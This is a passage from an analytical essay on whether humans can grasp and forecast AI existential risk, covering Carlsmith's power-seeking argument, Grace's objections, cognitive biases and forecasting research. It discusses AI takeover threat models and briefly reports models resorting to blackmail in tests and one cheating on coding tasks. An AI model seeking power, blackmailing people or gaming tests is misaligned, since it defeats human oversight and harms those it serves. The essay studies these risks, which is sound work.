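Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the outline explicit enough for people to argue about its parts. He says he has some sympathy with those who distrust all thinking about the distant future, but believes "we can do better than brute agnosticism". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six claims about what will be true by 2070:

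1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems will make plans and will understand what power would do for them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
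4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six to get the probability of the whole scenario. Someone who gave 80% to each would get about 26%. If a machine-learning researcher then persuaded them to lower the third premise to 20%, the total would fall to about 7%. People who disagree about the total can therefore find out which premise they disagree on and look for evidence about it. For example, the second premise depends largely on economics, and the third on how training works.

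Multiplying the six figures magnifies small errors. If each figure is 10% too low, the product is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of what it should be. Carlsmith also says his argument concerns one specific worry among many, so a low result would not mean that AI is safe.

The premises are also useful because they describe what is new about the danger in familiar terms. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A system that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. Nobody has faced a machine like that, but anyone who has dealt with a determined opponent can understand the description.

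Carlsmith lists "barriers to understanding" among the unusual difficulties of making AI systems safe. Understanding can be partial. An engineer might know that a system behaves badly when it expects to be shut down, and so be able to test for that, without knowing what happens inside it.

### Whether the outline relies on human analogies

If people can think about AI only by comparing it with familiar things, an outline made of comparisons could repeat the mistake it is meant to avoid. *Against most AI risk analogies* collects examples of such comparisons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The podcast host Rob Wiblin compares studying it to working out how an octopus will think when only its ancestor, the sea snail, exists. Yudkowsky compares a chatbot to a character played by an unseen actress.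 These comparisons suggest different things about AI. For instance, the actress has a private self behind her role, which the octopus may lack.

Vinge's argument about confinement has the same weakness. He asks readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so the AI he describes is a fast human. He recognized the problem. He called such a mind only weakly superhuman, complained that most speculation about superintelligence used this model, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" by a very fast dog would produce any human insight. Even Arbital's alien machine is easy to interpret only because its cables resemble human ones.

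One reply is that the analogies illustrate the argument, but its premises do not depend on them. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, mention no animals. He calls the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species, "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and chimpanzees did not design humans, whereas people will design AI.

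They do mention planning, objectives and power, and people learned those concepts from dealing with other people. This seems a less serious problem, because a concept can be useful outside the setting where people learned it. People borrow a human idea when they say that Deep Blue is trying to win, and that idea predicts the result very well. Borrowing human ideas would be a mistake if a superintelligence had nothing like stable objectives. It might still be dangerous, but the outline would not describe the danger.

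### Gaps in the abstract argument

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that people can discuss the danger in these terms but doubts that the terms are precise enough to support the conclusion. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument, including its idea of a goal. A system that always did whatever best served a single aim would have reason to seek control of everything useful to that aim. But a system can push towards a result without being so single-minded. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It reliably tidies the house, but nothing in it would lead it to look for strange new ways to get houses tidy. Companies want AI that pursues goals, but they may want something closer to this robot, especially if the single-minded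 kind causes trouble.

Grace also doubts that intelligence brings power as directly as the argument assumes. Humans owe much of their power to knowledge shared and accumulated over generations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat more intelligent than one person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. She grants that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so her objection is a stronger reason to expect a slower takeover than to rule one out.

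Grace's most general test is to replace "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, they should have destroyed the world. Corporations differ from AI systems in obvious ways, such as being made up of people, but Grace says the argument then has to include those differences.

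Carlsmith's version avoids some of this. He asks whether a system plans and understands the value of power, and tries not to rely on the idea that it maximises a single quantity. He notes in a footnote that human abilities limit human organisations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human corporation. But he cannot say how much planning, or how large an advantage in ability, would be enough for a takeover. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

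### Predicting a contest that has never taken place

People know that Stockfish will win because engines have been winning for years. According to *Just how good are modern chess computers*, by 2016 no human had won a game against a top engine in almost a decade. Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligences competing with humanity. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "unproven" because it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in taking over, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

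The world may also be less controllable than a chessboard. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between discs. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disc, and no amount of intelligence can overcome that. Such uncertainty matters less when an agent can correct its course, as the driver to the airport does when a road is closed, but it would make any plan that had to work without adjustment less likely to succeed.

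Barnett and colleagues think the lack of a record defeats the argument. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI, and they say that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligences but not earlier systems is unfalsifiable in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite the behaviour of existing systems in their online material. Some models resorted to blackmail in tests and one regularly cheated on coding tasks, which they regard as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human. But whether the motives are alien may not matter much, since a human-like system with great power and selfish aims would also be dangerous.

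A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues defends arguments that go beyond the available evidence. The commenter argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little, and that a chain of reasoning can be sound before anyone can test it. Both points are right, but the conclusion still depends on its premises, and researchers can test, at least in part, the claim that training tends to produce harmful motives by studying weaker systems. Until they know more about it, the prediction that humanity would lose is much less certain than the prediction about Stockfish.

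### How much of the original claim survives

Chess refutes the principle that people must match a superintelligence to know anything about what it would do. Yampolskiy's proof does not support that principle, because it concerns only predictions of exact decisions. Carlsmith and Grace can argue about whether a given kind of system would seek power, and can change their minds for stated reasons, so they must have a concept of losing control to AI. The claim that people cannot conceive of the danger is therefore false for loss of control, the risk to which its defenders most often apply it.

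It may still hold for other risks, because nobody can write premises about a catastrophe that no human concept describes. Knowing the outline also does not settle how likely a takeover is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, while Grace, who knows the same argument, thinks this is far from certain.

Knowing the danger only in outline also has limited practical value. A player who knows that Stockfish will win has good reason to refuse a bet on the game, or to insist that it start without its queen. But once the game has begun on equal terms, that knowledge does not help the player choose a move.

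## The view that people have the concepts but misjudge speed and scale

Someone can understand what losing control of AI would mean and still be badly wrong about how soon it might happen, and feel almost nothing about how much people would lose. Writers who take this view think the problem is poor judgement. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on more ordinary subjects, such as pollution, interest rates and drowned birds.

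### Anders on the hydrogen bomb

The German philosopher Günther Anders made an early version of the argument in 1956, when the new danger was the hydrogen bomb. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human"), he argued that people had fallen behind their own products, and called this distance the Promethean gap. Christian Fuchs (2017), in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, finds that the term covers several gaps, including those between production and imagination and between doing and feeling.

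Anders observed in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city, and that they can mourn one victim but not a million. He thought feeling has a limited capacity, as Kant had argued of reason, and he wanted a "Critique of Pure Feeling" to find those limits.

Anders feared that monstrous acts would be easier to commit than small ones because their results are harder to imagine. Someone about to kill a neighbour can picture the result, which may stop them, but nobody can picture the death of a whole country in the same way. The division of labour makes things worse, because each participant does one small job conscientiously and never sees the whole. In a 1957 essay, excerpted on the website Aphelis, he called even the people who control the bomb "fundamentally incompetent", through no fault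 of their own.

Anders's argument allows that people have the concept of nuclear destruction. He wrote that a city full of dead people "remains a mere word to us", but everyone knows what the word means. Two years later, in *The Human Condition*, Hannah Arendt went further. She thought people might never be able to think and speak about some of the things they could do, which comes close to cognitive closure. Anders left open whether people could stretch their feelings to fit their powers, and said that only repeated attempts would show. He did not measure the gap between the two, so his essay doesn't show how wide it is or whether it varies between people.

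### The price of 200,000 birds

Psychologists and economists have measured something close to this misjudgment of scale. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) collects their results for readers who assess catastrophes. In the study closest to Anders's point, researchers told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more when the number of birds was a hundred times larger.

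According to Yudkowsky, the most widely accepted explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. The number of birds hardly affects the image. People may also be paying for the satisfaction of having helped, or naming whatever sum they are willing to spend on "the environment".

Scope neglect extends to human deaths. When a survey raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 600 times, the amount respondents would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times. Another study found no effect from multiplying the number of lives saved by ten. Yudkowsky cites evidence that people's feelings about deaths follow a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase adds the same amount of concern, so going from 10 million deaths to 100 million adds no more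 concern than going from 10 to 100.

The bird survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Its questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population, from much less than 1% to about 2%, so respondents who looked at the percentages had some reason to give similar answers. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody said that 2,000 birds were worth as much as 200,000. The economist Richard Carson, who worked on the drinking-water survey, reviewed studies of this kind in 1997 and concluded that most well-designed ones do find people willing to pay more for a larger benefit. But in the drinking-water survey, the amount people would pay rose only fourfold when the risk rose 600-fold.

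People usually encounter dangers one at a time, as those respondents did with the birds. Someone who reads about a chatbot's bad medical advice on Monday and about human extinction on Tuesday may be equally upset on both days, and would have to compare the two to notice that their reactions didn't reflect the difference in scale.

### Growth that compounds

Scope neglect affects how much people care about a danger, while exponential growth bias affects when they expect it to arrive. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and Exponential Growth*, recall the legend of a reward in grain, with each square of a chessboard holding twice as many grains as the one before. Filling all 64 squares takes 2^64 − 1 grains, far more than the world harvests today.

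In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an air pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is about 22,000. In their experiments it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value.

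The series *y* = e^(*bx*) grows by a factor of e^*b* at each step. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people in the earlier experiments continued such a series as though the factor were αe^(β*b*), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. In the pollution series *b* is 1, so the index rises by 172% a year. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would expect it to rise by 22% a year and would predict a value of about 400.

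People extend linear trends much more accurately than exponential ones. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people continue the trends in scatterplots and found that they extended linear ones precisely and with little bias.

Many people's estimates of economic growth fall below even a straight-line projection. Econlib (2009) quotes a study in which participants estimated the total effect of steady economic growth. The correct answer was 238.64%, which is what 5% a year comes to over 25 years. About nine in ten guessed too low, and only 10% to 15% gave an answer between half the true value and double it. Adding 5% twenty-five times, without compounding, gives 125%, which falls inside that range, so most participants guessed lower than that. Experts also underestimated, but by less.

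In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman used a national survey that asked American households what they would expect to repay, in twelve monthly instalments, for $1,000 worth of furniture, and what interest rate this implied. If a household said $1,200, the rate might appear to be 20%, but it would actually be about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Nearly everyone gave too low a rate. The more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them. This correlation does not prove that the bias caused the debts, but it suggests that the error matters outside the laboratory.

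### Disasters that people remember

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how common various causes of death are. The participants thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many, and they wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study counted the deaths that two newspapers reported. People's errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective reporting (0.85 and 0.89).

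Memory can limit which disasters people prepare for. Residents of flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to worry about, and many refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Dams and levees prevent the frequent small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. When a big flood comes, it causes enough damage to raise the average yearly loss. Yudkowsky suspects that people likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody has experienced it.

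This view comes closest to the original argument that people depend on experience, but it supports a weaker conclusion. People who live on a flood plain know what a bigger flood would be. An engineer with the same memories can estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood and build a levee to withstand it.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use the heuristic to win support for regulation. They report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. They recommend telling such stories because people can easily imagine them. But searches measure curiosity, and someone may look up regulation without having changed their view of how likely any danger is.

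### A straight line and a curve through METR's measurements

Progress in AI can be used to test how people extend a trend. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a 50% time horizon for many of them. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

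Suppose someone had used those two figures to predict the horizon of a model released on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The horizon had grown by 260 minutes in 273 days, or 0.95 minutes a day, so a straight line gives 320 + 73 × 0.95, or about 390 minutes. Growth at a constant percentage, which means doubling every 113 days, gives 320 × 2^(73/113), or about 500 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that day, and METR's figure for its horizon is 719 minutes.

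Both guesses were too low, and the straight-line guess was further off. But the measurements are very imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was about 170 to 730 minutes, which includes both guesses and the outcome. For Opus 4.6, METR first reported about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours.

The figures are also not directly comparable, because the 719 minutes include a correction METR made to its statistical model in March 2026 and the two earlier figures do not. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If it took the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet unchanged, the guesses would fall to about 310 and 380 minutes and miss by even more.

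Over a few weeks, a straight line and a curve give similar results. A year after Opus 4.5, the line reaches about 11 hours and the curve about 50, which is longer than METR's current tasks can reliably measure. Two data points cannot show which is right, and anyone who draws the curve assumes that growth will continue at the same rate.

### Whether people can learn to do better

Presenting exponential growth as a falling quantity can reduce people's errors in judging it. For example, one can ask how much land each person will have instead of how many people will live on each square kilometre. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) tested falling quantities in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. The error shrank considerably, and about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers.

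In three studies at the end of March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading linearly. Instructing people to avoid this mistake raised both their estimates of its growth and their support for social distancing.

*How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) compared several ways of describing one hypothetical outbreak. In the outbreak, a country has 974 cases and the number grows by 26% a day, reaching about a million after 30 days. If protective measures cut the growth to 9% a day, the country has only about 13,000 cases after 30 days. Most participants greatly underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. Describing the growth in doubling times, three days without the measures and eight with them, reduced the error but did not remove it. When asked how much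 time the measures would gain before the country reached a million cases, the median participant correctly answered about 50 days.

Knowing about the bias does not reliably correct it. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither special instructions about exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved people's guesses. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Schonger and Sele later found that highly educated people show the bias even when they are aware of it. Lammers and his colleagues had more success with instructions, perhaps because their participants were thinking about a real epidemic. It seems safer to change how the figures are presented than to rely on readers to correct their own intuition. For example, "doubles every four months" is probably better than "grows by about 19% a month", which describes the same rate.

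### Errors in the other direction

People sometimes overestimate new technology as well as underestimate it, so they can't correct their mistakes just by raising all their estimates.

People can also apply the lesson about exponential growth too broadly. If 974 cases kept doubling every three days, they would exceed the world's population in under ten weeks. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home or become immune, and many other growing quantities level off too. In the pollution experiment, a low guess was wrong because the researchers had chosen a formula and asked people to continue it. AI progress has no preset formula, so a person who expects it to slow may not be biased.

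People also underestimate how long tasks will take, which is known as the planning fallacy. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, psychology students took 55 days on average to complete their theses, 22 days longer than they had predicted and seven days longer than their worst-case predictions. Developers could easily make the same mistake when they predict when they will finish a more powerful AI system.

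The availability heuristic can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it, as it did for the participants who overrated homicide. Yudkowsky complains that reporters recall the *Terminator* films almost as though they were historical cases. A person who does that may fear AI more than the evidence justifies, or fear the wrong kind of danger from it.

In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers overestimated how much AI helped them, even after using it. The trial involved 16 open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools for each task. The developers expected the tools to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards thought they had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts consulted by METR also overestimated the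 benefit, with economists predicting a 39% saving in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR studied only 16 developers, so its estimate of the slowdown was imprecise, with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 40%. The developers also knew their projects very well, which probably made the tools less useful to them.

METR published the first results of a follow-up in February 2026. Ten developers from the original trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

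The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what current tools do. It is still good evidence about human judgement, because the developers had just finished the work they were describing and got the direction of the effect wrong. They understood what it means to work faster, and anyone with a record of their hours could have corrected them.

### Error and inability

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) repeats the physicist Albert Bartlett's well-known remark that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function. The paper reports no experiments of its own, and the published ones do not justify the word "inability", because the researchers who run them know the right answers and most participants could find those answers with a calculator. Bartlett himself gave a lecture on exponential growth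 well over a thousand times, presumably because he thought people could understand it.

Trippenbach and colleagues make the narrower claim that the bias makes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, feel unrealistic to the public. That may be true, but they did not test it. The error described in the experiments is accepting a doubling time and then getting the date wrong. Someone who doubts that the doubling will continue may not be mistaken, and that can only be judged from the evidence on AI progress.

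Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about using psychology to win arguments, saying that anyone who thinks an opponent is biased should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong. His own history illustrates how much an opinion can depend on a general feeling about a technology. He once expected AI to bring greater benefits than any other technology and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After working through the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits but worried more about AI than about other technologies. Critics of his present views may think he was right the first time.

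Anders's gap in feeling may be harder to close. Yudkowsky quotes Albert Szent-Györgyi, the discoverer of vitamin C, who said that he would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead. Someone who recognizes this gap in themselves, as Szent-Györgyi did, can still put a hundred million deaths into a calculation and act on the result, but they may not feel moved to do the calculation.

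Training improves people's judgement, but they remain overconfident. In one experiment described in Yudkowsky's chapter, people answered factual questions by giving ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside the range 34% of the time. The researchers then showed them their results, explained calibration at length and gave them new questions. This time the true value fell outside their ranges 19% of the time, still nearly ten times as often as the 2% they had allowed for.

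## The view that trained judgement and structured foresight are good enough

People who take calibration training remain overconfident, but an organisation need not rely on one person with a few hours of training. It can track its forecasters' accuracy, give the work to those with good records, and combine their answers. Defenders of expert foresight argue that these methods make up for most individual limits, so a group can judge a danger well enough to act on it even if none of its members could alone.

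The evidence for this view comes mainly from world politics, where researchers have scored forecasts since the 1980s. Whether it applies to AI depends on how far ahead the forecasts looked and which mistakes the methods correct.

### Tetlock's political experts

The first large study was discouraging. From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each question listed every possible answer, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget. This let Tetlock compare his experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that picked answers at random. About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did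 not.

Open Philanthropy, which has studied how far it can trust the forecasts behind its grants, reproduces the average scores. Experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions about the next year or two, and by 16 on longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead. People forecasting outside their own field missed by 15 points on the shorter questions and 14 on the longer ones. The experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes on the shorter questions and 13% on the longer ones, compared with 14% and 13% for the outsiders' forecasts.

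Knowing a subject professionally therefore helped very little. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts did beat random guessing, though they had trouble beating outsiders and simple projections of how often things usually happen.

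The accuracy of the experts' forecasts depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. Tetlock used two terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts "hedgehogs" if they explained everything with one big idea and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. The foxes forecast better. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew so many facts they could use to defend their big idea.

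### The IARPA tournaments

If accuracy depends on habits of thought, people might be able to learn it. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, tested this with a competition from 2011 to 2015. Research teams answered the same set of about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. They had to submit updated probabilities every day, and IARPA scored them against the average forecast of a control group.

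Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

The project randomly assigned many of its volunteers to work with or without training, and alone or in teams, to measure the effects of training and teamwork. The training took less than an hour. It taught people to begin with a base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened before, and to average their estimates when they had more than one. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Volunteers who worked in teams, where they could share information and criticise one another's reasoning, were 23% more accurate in the first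 year than those who worked alone.

At the end of each year the project also put the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if they had only been lucky. New superforecasters also became about 50% more accurate, but the project did not choose them at random, and they gained talented colleagues and a reputation to defend, so the improvement does not measure talent alone.

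The best-known claim about the project is that its forecasters beat professional analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that much of this gap came from how the two groups' forecasts were combined. When the volunteers used a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups did about equally well, which is still impressive for amateurs reading the news.

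Most of the project's questions looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy reprints a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports that looks a little further ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at putting more than 50% on the right answer. Superforecasters were still well above chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing.

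IARPA also supplied the tournament's questions, so forecasters only had to estimate how likely each event was once it had been described to them. Somebody managing a new technology has to notice what might happen as well as estimate how likely it is.

### Why a crowd beats most of its members

Averaging works because people make different mistakes. Suppose *N* people forecast an event, with probabilities *f*₁ to *f*ₙ and a mean of *m*. The outcome *o* is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. Each person's error, *f* − *o*, is the sum of their distance from the group, *f* − *m*, and the group's own error, *m* − *o*. If one squares these errors and averages them, the cross terms cancel, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. What remains is:

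(*m* − *o*)² = average of (*f* − *o*)² − variance of the forecasts

The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. So the crowd can never do worse than its average member, and the more its members disagree, the larger its advantage.

If three people give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to an event that then happens, their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The squared error of their average forecast is lower by the variance of the forecasts, 0.06, which makes it 0.25. The average forecast is still worse than the best individual one, but nobody knew in advance whose that would be.

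Now suppose the three had said 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Their average error is about 0.81 and the variance of their forecasts is less than 0.002, so the crowd's error is also about 0.81. Averaging barely reduced the error because all three were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The best reply to the claim that groups can make up for individual limits is that their members may all make the same mistake. If they misjudge AI because they all draw on the same human experience, asking more people will not reveal the error. Their agreement may even look like a reason for confidence. The designers of Castle Bravo would have gained nothing by averaging their estimates of its yield, because they had all overlooked the contribution of lithium-7.

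More elaborate ways of combining forecasts have the same weakness. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence and each says 70%, their combined evidence may justify a higher figure. The Good Judgment Project therefore often pushed its averages away from 50%, turning 70% into something like 85%. But if all ten had read the same misleading article, this adjustment would make the average less accurate.

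A defender of crowds can answer that panels should recruit people who think differently. This is good advice and helps if somebody already has the missing idea. It helps less with an unconceived possibility, which nobody on the panel has thought of.

### Delphi studies and scenario planning

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get useful answers from experts without putting them in a room together. A typical study has five steps:

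1. The organisers choose a panel with different kinds of knowledge and write precise questions.
2. Each member answers alone and anonymously, giving reasons.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary, usually the median answer, the range of the middle half, and the reasons on each side.
4. Members revise their answers or explain why they are keeping them.
5. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing, then report the final median and the remaining disagreement.

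Anonymity keeps members from deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most, and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. From the summary, all members learn facts that only one or two of them knew. Reporting the spread keeps the organisers from presenting a divided panel as united.

In an early RAND study, published by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last. Nobody ever learned the right number, so the study can't show whether the experts became more accurate as their estimates converged.

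Researchers have tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of how well panels of specialists would judge something new.

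Governments also use less formal versions. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a British government platform where officials, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics forecast anonymously and can vote for one another's comments. Researchers have since put questions about AI to forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and a Delphi panel on AI reported results in 2026.

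Scenario planning is meant to correct a different mistake, preparing for only one future. Planners start from a decision an organisation has to make. They list the forces that could affect it, such as population or energy prices, and separate what is nearly certain from what is uncertain. They often take the two most important uncertainties, choose two possible outcomes for each, and write a story about each of the four combinations. The organisation tests its plans against all four stories and picks signs that would show which one is starting to happen. At Shell, Pierre Wack's planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis, so the company's managers had already thought about it when it came.

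Scenarios draw people's attention to possibilities, which a forecasting tournament does not do. But planners usually attach no probabilities to scenarios, so nobody can score them. Vivid stories can also make too many futures seem likely. When Tetlock had experts imagine several futures in detail, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The open-minded foxes were the most affected. An organisation might therefore do better to use scenarios to draw up its questions and separate forecasts to answer them.

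### Forecasts that look decades ahead

Many questions about AI concern the next ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts that far ahead are, and found it hard to learn much from old ones.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. Someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how reliable. Even for precise predictions, the data needed to check them had sometimes disappeared. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and often nobody had planned to check their answers, so they had little incentive to be accurate. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so it was impossible to tell whether accurate ones reflected skill or easy questions. Few studies could show what had made some forecasts better than others.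 Muehlhauser also doubted whether the old questions were similar enough to the ones a grant-maker has to answer.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it had problems too. It treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which seems fairly close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985.

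In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious. He later had some evidence from two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, whom he had asked to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of their forecasts could be scored by 2022. Both groups estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion, and the 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. Tetlock had left out cases that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

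India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast more accurately than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They did not do this by predicting proliferation everywhere. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also beat a rule that always predicted the average rate of change over the period, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. But expertise gave no advantage on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

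A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that the proliferation specialists were better at any probability threshold a decision-maker might choose for acting, while the border specialists were not.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most when they were predicting 25 years ahead. At 5 and 10 years, a more complex method that tries to account for differences in what people know did best, but at 25 years a plain average was slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people's special knowledge had lost its value by then, and that most of the remaining disagreement was random error.

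The study also tested whether people raise their risk estimates correctly for longer periods. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. By the same reasoning, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Participants' estimates were closer to this pattern than to the results of simply adding the risks together. But when their first estimate was 10% or more, most raised their later estimates too little. The proliferation specialists made this mistake least.

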